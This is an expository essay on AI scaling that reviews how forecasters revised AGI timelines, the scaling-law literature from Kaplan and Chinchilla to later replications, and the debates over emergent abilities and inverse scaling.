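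Gwern and Nostalgebraist were mostly judging different claims. Gwern was asking whether enlarging the same design would keep improving results. He had doubted that it would, so the answer surprised him. Nostalgebraist already accepted that it would, and was asking whether prompting a language model with examples could lead to general reasoning. He saw little evidence that it could. In a later review of his own post, he stood by most of his criticism but no longer called the paper dull, because it was valuable to learn what happened across such a large jump in scale. He had also assumed that nobody would use prompting in practice, so he was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 for use through prompting.

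One commenter in the thread said the paper raised their probability that developers could keep scaling up language models from 60% to 90%, and their probability that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away from about 20% to 30%. They said this wasn't much of a change, though it had changed their gut feeling. But the first increase multiplies the odds by 6, while the second multiplies them by only 1.7. The difference seems sensible, since GPT-3 was much more direct evidence about whether scaling would continue than about when AI would transform the world.

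### Cotra's revision came mostly from rethinking the question

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of the GPT-3 period. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined on the podcast AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and then when a developer could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the forecast, gives its results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

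In a 2022 revision, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040. She calculated that, to justify the higher probability, what she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and new AI results came only fifth and sixth. The most important was that she had lowered the ability she thought a model would need, from doing nearly everything a remote scientist does to automating most of machine-learning research, because the resulting systems could then speed up the rest. This also made it more plausible that training would need less computation. She had thought a model might need to practise on tasks that take hours, so that it could learn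 new skills quickly, but a model that writes code can learn from much shorter ones. She also corrected an estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low.

The continued success of scaling changed her view only a little, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaled-up versions of 2020 methods would work at an affordable size. Suppose she had thought that, if these methods were going to fail, there was a 20% chance the failure would be visible by 2022. Two years without a visible failure would then have raised her estimate from 80% to only 83%.

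One reader objected to Cotra's most important reason. Automating researchers speeds up progress a lot only if researchers are the bottleneck, and the reader thought compute often was. Cotra had mentioned surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, but the record results on MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (exam questions) came from fairly simple techniques and massive amounts of compute. On this view, her evidence supported the importance of compute more than a rapid takeover of AI research by AI.

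Cotra and another reader disagreed about whether one scaling result implied longer or shorter timelines. In 2022 DeepMind published a study of a model called Chinchilla, which showed that making the best use of compute required more training data for a model of a given size than developers had thought. Cotra counted this as a reason for longer timelines, because her method fixed the size of the model in advance. The reader thought that more efficient training could only bring AI closer. They were holding different things constant. Using more data per model increases the compute needed to train a brain-sized model in the best way, but a better balance of size and data reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. The underlying disagreement is about whether the size of the human brain is a good guide to the size an AI needs.

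Cotra described two opposing pressures on her judgment. A large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to change her forecast too little. But most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and for two years people had constantly told her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

Neither version of her forecast predicted software progress accurately. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she came close on how much developers would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over six years, the first rate makes training about five times as efficient and the second about 730 times. She had warned in her report that she had researched this part of the model least. In 2022 she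 expected software to improve faster than she had modelled, though her reason was that companies would invest more in research. Her median has since moved to 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so it isn't directly comparable with her earlier dates.

### Patel has kept the date and changed the question

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) saw reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040, or much sooner, if language models kept improving with scale. Otherwise, the path to AGI looked much longer and harder to him. He wrote most of the essay as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic opened by arguing that developers would run out of high-quality training text the following year.

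He later published *The Scaling Era*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, and gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 while discussing the book on the Limitless Podcast. That figure alone doesn't determine how confident he is in scaling. If he thinks AGI by 2040 is 80% likely if scaling works and 20% likely if it doesn't, his forecast implies about a 67% chance that scaling works. If he instead thinks those probabilities are 70% and 10%, it implies about an 83% chance.

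The change is clearer in his questions to Sutton and Amodei, which were about scaling up reinforcement learning, not quite the method his essay began with. Success with reinforcement learning would therefore support his forecast for 2040 without showing that the Skeptic was wrong about text.

### Forecasts moved back in 2025 and forward in 2026

Several professional AI forecasters pushed their predicted dates back during 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed his median forecast for AGI from 2032 to 2031 in April, then to 2033 in July. He made the July change because the group had corrected its model, so it provides little evidence about scaling.

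Ryan Greenblatt's revision was based more on AI results. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that full automation of AI research within three years now looked about half as likely as before. He extrapolated the trend in time horizons and expected that in about four years models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He thought growth in compute would probably be slowing by then. His median for full automation moved from around January 2032 to January 2034. He had become less confident in an acceleration but had not concluded that scaling had failed, since he was still extrapolating steady improvement.

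By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was moving slightly the other way. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They had previously relied on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards. So they added two other measures, the leading company's revenue and how much AI speeds up its programmers.

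They prefer the second measure. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the extra speed is *u* − 1, and the simplest form of the model assumes that this doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make *u* equal to 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

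The date depends heavily on the current speed-up from AI, which is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4x on average, but they may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x in an experiment, but thinks these figures are too low because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, a current speed-up of 4x would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, while 1.04x would push it back to spring 2030.

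All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. But the measures are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for all of them and each one sets the same quantity in the same larger model. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before settling on his inputs. Brendan Halstead, the newest of the three forecasters, thought his results were too confident, so he lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

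The group also clarified that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had been ignoring them. Differences between the 2026 dates and older ones could therefore reflect this change in assumptions rather than new evidence.

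### Why a shorter timeline need not mean more faith in compute

The dramatic changes of mind come from sceptics, because the same evidence changes a believer's estimate much less. But Gwern's years of small updates probably mattered more than he acknowledges. If reading the GPT-3 paper multiplied the odds that scaling would continue by 6, as it did for the commenter, someone still at 1% in 2020 would have reached only about 6%, and would probably have kept calling the idea numerology.

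The forecasters also treated surprises differently. GPT-3 led Gwern to replace his whole theory of where good algorithms come from. Nostalgebraist asked whether a surprising jump might be noise, which protects against hype but can delay a change of mind until the evidence is overwhelming. Cotra responded to surprises by changing particular parts of a model, so readers could see which assumption each surprise affected. This makes her approach easier to criticise, which is mostly an advantage, but she still overlooked the assumption that turned out to be furthest off.

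That mistake also shows why a forecaster's AGI date is a poor measure of their confidence in scaling. If algorithms improve by 200% a year instead of 30%, AGI should come sooner, but compute accounts for less of the progress. A forecaster who learned only this would have to shorten their timeline and become less confident that compute drives progress.

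## How reliably does more compute reduce a model's prediction error?

The claim that more compute reliably reduces a model's prediction error, or loss, is easier to test than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and check whether a larger model's loss falls on that curve.

### Three sets of experiments

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as the training set grows. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field, they trained networks on subsets of a dataset, the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and looked for the best model at each size.

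In every field, error was proportional to *m*^(−*b*), a power law in which *m* is the amount of data and *b* is a constant. For models that predict words, *b* was about 0.066, so ten times as much data lowered the loss by 14%. For image recognition, *b* was about 0.31, so ten times as much data roughly halved the error. Existing theory had predicted that *b* would be 0.5 or more. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but didn't increase *b*.

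When the larger language models' error rose above the trend line, Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor settings, searched for better ones and closed much of the gap. Searching for better settings is sensible engineering, but it makes the scaling law harder to refute, because researchers look for mistakes mainly when a model misses the line.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, extended the work to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters. When they used the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.050), where *C* is training compute. The trend held over a 100-million-fold range of compute. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even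 when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study that introduced Chinchilla, trained more than 400 transformers. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final losses:

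*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the predicted loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Losses are in nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, so they aren't directly comparable with the bits per character in Gwern's essay.

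The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With 100 times as much compute, split into ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, or about 1.81. The total loss falls by only 6%, but the part above *E*, the only part that training can remove, falls by half.

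### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues thought model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. Developers had mostly followed Kaplan's rule. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, but under Hoffmann's rule a model of its size should have trained on about 3.7 trillion.

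DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark.

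Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' failure to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little. They reproduced the older procedure and corrected it one step at a time, measuring the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows as *C*^*a*. On one dataset, *a* started at 0.84. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size then lowered it to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla. Before that tuning, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length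 of each run had lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Pearce and Song (2024) explained most of the gap differently in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process. These parameters are a negligible share of a large model but a big share of a small one. When Pearce and Song left them out of the Chinchilla formula and looked only at small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 behind the older advice.

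In both explanations, an accounting choice that hardly affects large models distorted the trend among small ones, and developers extrapolated that trend to models hundreds of times larger. Loss still fell as they added compute, but they used more than necessary.

### What the replication corrected

The Chinchilla formula had errors too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper by reading each dot's position and colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which its other two estimation methods supported. Margins of error as narrow as those DeepMind stated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

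One cause was that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The other was that the Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. This correction strengthened Chinchilla's practical conclusion, because the new fit supports the advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter.

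| Constants | Loss at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Loss at 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Loss with unlimited model size and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The two fits predict similar losses at Chinchilla's own scale, but their estimates of the lowest achievable loss differ by 0.13, which is as large as the reduction the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. A forecaster can therefore trust the formula's predictions near the data much more than its estimate of that minimum.

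### Ord's scaling paradox

If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. This is the basis of what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "scaling paradox": scaling has produced impressive models, even though the laws that inspired it show that accuracy improves extremely slowly with compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In computer science such powers are rarely higher than 3, and Ord says a problem whose compute requirement grew as the 20th power would rarely be considered tractable. The slow improvement is hard to see in the usual charts because both axes are logarithmic and the designers have stretched a shallow slope to fill the frame.

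Ord thinks supporters of scaling were impressed because developers could afford to spend thousands of times more than they had been spending, and because the eventual benefits might justify even that expense. He doesn't conclude that scaling failed. His argument is about how much progress costs, so it bears more on the claim that compute-driven progress will continue than on the claim that more compute reduces prediction error.

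The exponent of 0.05 exaggerates the problem because its formula assumes that the loss can fall to zero. If some of the loss is impossible to remove, no amount of compute will halve the total, and the removable part is a better measure of progress. Kaplan and colleagues made this point by imagining random tokens added to every passage. The tokens would raise the loss by a constant, so only the loss above that constant would be meaningful. Pearce and Song calculate that the removable part is proportional to *C*^(−0.178). Halving it takes about 50 times as much compute, which is less than the 70-fold increases that Ord gives for the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The returns are still poor, since by this measure the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy.

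Another reply is that a small reduction in loss may bring a large gain in ability, as in Gwern's example of the pronouns. Kaplan and colleagues also suspected that the smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what models can do. The same improvement can look tiny or enormous depending on the units. With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.088 nats per token, or about 4%. But over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the better model would give the actual text a probability about 10³⁸ times higher. Neither number measures whether the better model can do a job that the older one couldn't, so the reply depends on evidence about abilities.

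### Forecasting a few orders of magnitude ahead

Within the range of models that researchers have trained, scaling laws fit the results well but only approximately. The Chinchilla formula assumes that the effects of model size and data add up, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that they don't fully separate. Porian and colleagues found that better tuning greatly lowered the loss of small models but hardly changed that of larger ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make the curve look too steep, and extending it produces forecasts that are too optimistic. With rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), though extrapolating from them still takes care.

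OpenAI ran the strongest test of extrapolation. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, which used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its partial results, they predicted its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which GPT-4 hadn't trained on. OpenAI reported that the fitted law predicted this loss "with high accuracy".

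Because the researchers made the forecast before they had the result, they couldn't adjust the formula to fit. But OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together, and it might not have published a failed forecast. It also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The forecast covered only one run, by a team that had designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. A developer that changes its data or methods as it scales up can't expect the same accuracy.

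*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a more detailed test, using models of particle collisions. The physicists fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The worst prediction of loss was off by 0.66%. This is impressive, but a percentage of total loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of the loss may never change. For a language model at Chinchilla's scale, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, so an error of 0.66% would be around a seventh of the expected gain.

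Forecasts of a model's loss become less reliable the further they extrapolate, because uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each additional factor of ten in compute (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026). If the true exponent differs from the estimate by 0.02, a forecast of the removable loss will be off by about 10% after a hundredfold increase in compute and about 32% after a millionfold one. Forecasts of benchmark scores may have a shorter range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), they were useful only up to about a hundredfold increase in compute on the benchmark tested.

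Changing the training data can also change the scaling curve. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web dataset, made by filtering it, removing duplicates or rewriting it with a language model. The exponents differed between versions, and the version that worked best for small models wasn't always best for large ones. This partly answers Ord, who argues that better algorithms make training cheaper without improving how it scales. If better data can raise the exponent, returns to compute aren't fixed. But in these fits a higher exponent usually came with a larger coefficient, which partly offsets it, so a higher exponent doesn't guarantee a lower loss at the scales developers can afford.

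### What happens when the text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass through the data, so their formula describes training on fresh text. With the corrected constants, it predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.89 if trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer with ten times as much text could reach that loss with about 100 times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

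Developers can reuse text instead. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same data about four times was almost as good as training on fresh text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, with gains ending at 40. In the 2023 formula, each repetition is worth less than the last, so reuse can't make a dataset worth more than a fixed multiple of its size, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains. For example, if each pass were worth 90% of the previous one, endless repetition would be worth as much as a fresh dataset ten times the size.

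That formula predicts that loss will level off, but in newer experiments, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that it rose, both in pre-training and in later training on specialised data. The loss rises because the model overfits, meaning it learns accidental details of the training text that don't help it predict other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the loss added by overfitting grows faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. This is a problem for the compute-driven view, since larger models and more passes are the two obvious ways to use extra compute on a fixed body of text.

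Still, a developer can stop training when the loss reaches its lowest point. That minimum varies less with the training settings than the rest of the loss curve does, according to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), so it may also be easier to forecast. When text is scarce, extra compute would therefore more often fail to lower the loss than make the model worse.

### No fit supports extrapolation without limit

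Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling law had to fail eventually, because their recipe increased data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would drop below what they thought possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Ord's figures, and its loss still fit OpenAI's scaling curve. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown in the meantime that data should grow much faster, which removed the reason for expecting a limit at that point. The predicted limit therefore applied only to the original recipe, and loss kept falling after developers changed it.

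Theory can't yet predict where a real limit would be. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a power law for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. They suggest that scaling laws may arise because a few words are very common and many are rare. Their predictions closely match experiments on real text, but they say first-principles explanations of scaling laws remain limited even in simple settings.

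The fits to real models don't determine the floor precisely either. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor, *E*, has a standard error of 0.03, and their formula puts the loss at 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP only 0.07 above it. If the other constants are held fixed, moving *E* up or down by two standard errors changes that gap to 0.01 or 0.13.

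## Does lower prediction error make models more capable?

The loss claim supports the capability claim only if models that predict text better also do better at tasks people care about. A developer could know exactly how far the loss could fall and still not know whether a lower loss would make the model more useful.

### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time, so a fairly small improvement on each step makes it more than five times as likely to finish.

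The same thing happens if we start from the loss, which is −ln *p* nats for a step with accuracy *p*. In this table, the loss halves with each row.

| Loss per step (nats) | Accuracy on one step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

If the first two models each tried 100 ten-step problems, the first would probably solve none and the second one or two. A tester might conclude that scaling wasn't helping, even though the second model would do obviously better on one-step problems.

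Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. On a question with two options, a model answers correctly if it gives the right option a probability above 50%. Raising that probability from 20% to 45% doesn't change the score, but raising it from 45% to 55% turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Lower loss sometimes brings no improvement on a given task. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting recipes, which won't help it with algebra. A better predictor can even do worse on a task if the most likely next words give the wrong answer.

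### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers soon took up dxu and nostalgebraist's disagreement about the jumps in GPT-3's results. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't have predicted it. They list more than twenty examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

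One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3's curve had stayed flat. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested a different one. But PaLM, a Google model of similar design trained with about eight times as much compute, scored above chance. Dxu had guessed that a flat curve might rise in a larger model, and in this case it did.

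The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, though. Wei and colleagues point out that better data can lower it. In one set of experiments, training models to follow instructions helped only at around 10²³ FLOP, but other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When they counted how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. On a much larger set of problems, even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict rule,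 at rates too low for a short test to detect.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two of its 39 scoring rules. One gives no credit unless the whole answer matches, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two rules anyway. But the jumps that a family of Google models had shown on some tasks also disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

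The Brier score is also flawed because it can improve without a model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with two models that ignore the question. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that is always certain of the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75 (lower is better). A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore reflect better-calibrated guessing, and the ability to answer the questions could still arrive suddenly. The paper also reports that some jumps in performance remain under continuous scoring rules and begin once pre-training loss falls below a threshold.

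Other researchers have defended emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, remains discontinuous when the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes in measurements of the models themselves, which don't depend on any pass mark. This evidence makes real jumps more plausible, but it doesn't show that they caused the jumps in BIG-Bench scores.

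Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but not all. It matters less to users than to forecasters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with four of its five digits right, so for them the strict rule measures the right thing and the jump is real. But a forecaster who can measure accuracy on single steps in small models may be able to predict the jump.

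Neither side denies that the larger models ended up better at these tasks. The dispute makes a flat curve weaker evidence against the capability claim, because performance may be improving in ways the curve doesn't show. But a flat curve won't necessarily rise soon. Supporters of the claim can check whether the probability of the right answer is already rising relative to the wrong ones.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

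*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models perform worse. The organisers tested entries on several families of models, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and kept some families private so that nobody could tailor a task to them. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none met the criteria for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

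| Suspected cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions. | Asked to end a quote with "heavy", the model writes that absence makes the heart grow "fonder". |
| The model imitates human mistakes. | It rejects a valid argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet. |
| The model does an easier task instead. | Asked what a beagle is not, it answers "dog" rather than "pigeon". |
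| Correct examples in the prompt mislead it. | After seeing only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, it judges a new bet by its outcome rather than its odds. |

These tasks show that lower loss can make a model worse at something easy, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because the contest paid people to search for failures.

Many of the trends also reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. It got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one. Their tentative explanation is that small models can't do either the real task or an easier one they could mistake for it, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models do the easier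 task and score below chance, while large models can ignore the easier task and do the real one.

Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the remaining four tasks. When the prompt also showed the reasoning, PaLM models of every size correctly answered nearly all of the arguments like the one about John's dog, so some of the failures had more to do with the prompt than with the models' abilities. But a recovery doesn't always mean that scale has solved the problem, since the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest on several tasks.

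GPT-4's results were also mixed. McKenzie and colleagues report that it was nearly perfect on the arguments but scored below chance on the altered quotes, lower than every GPT-3 model. On another task, models had to copy or capitalise a sentence that contained an instruction, such as to list the seven dwarves, without obeying it. Models improved until about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, as they became good enough at following instructions to obey the one in the sentence. So a trend among small models, whether up or down, can reverse in larger ones.

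Inverse scaling also occurs in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models do worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The pattern appears in four model families, including Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The paper also reports a very large effect on these problems, but that is partly because it selected the problems on which larger models did worse, and with enough problems, some will show that pattern by chance.

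### Most single tasks don't follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides a more representative test, because it re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study, none of them chosen for their failures. It tested whether performance on each task was a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss, which would let forecasters extrapolate from small models. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fitted well.

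Performance got worse on some of the other 28, while on others it rose and fell, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. On some, it improved along an S-shaped curve, which supports the capability claim but makes extrapolating from the flat part unreliable. The 39% therefore measures how often this kind of forecast works, and understates how often larger models are better.

Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Lourie and his co-authors compared two studies that used the same set of common-sense questions but different numbers of answer options. Performance rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The comparison left out one task because the first study's version had the wrong answers marked as correct.

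The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. When researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on two web datasets had the same scores on a sentence-completion test at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, one dataset seemed to produce much better models at the same loss. On another test, switching from web text to code reversed which dataset looked better.

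These results are compatible with a finding that *Small-Scale Experiments* describes. When models are pre-trained on the same data, those with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. But a forecaster can know that two models with a loss of 2.5 do equally well on a task without knowing how well a model with a loss of 2.3 will do. The finding supports a link between lower loss and greater ability when the data are fixed, though Lourie and colleagues show that the relationship is often irregular and can change when the data do. Most developers change their data between models, so they can't rely on a comparison of the models' losses.

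### How much ability a given amount of compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared benchmark scores with pre-training compute without using loss. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 additional models, all with weights that anyone can download. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and most have had further training after pre-training, often by people other than the original developer.

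Models built with the same compute vary widely, so an average would mostly reflect how many bad ones people had uploaded. The researchers instead estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this upper boundary with an S-shaped curve:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*)))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, *y*₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve and *L* is the distance from bottom to top. The constants *a* and *b* set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 70% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 54% on difficult competition maths. It is 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on reasoning about short stories and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

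To test whether the boundary stays the same over time, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the boundary hasn't moved, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six tasks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was competition maths, where newer models kept scoring above the old boundary. Instruction-following also deviated, but less, and mainly at the first check. The boundaries also fitted models released as late as March 2026 fairly well, again with maths as the main exception.

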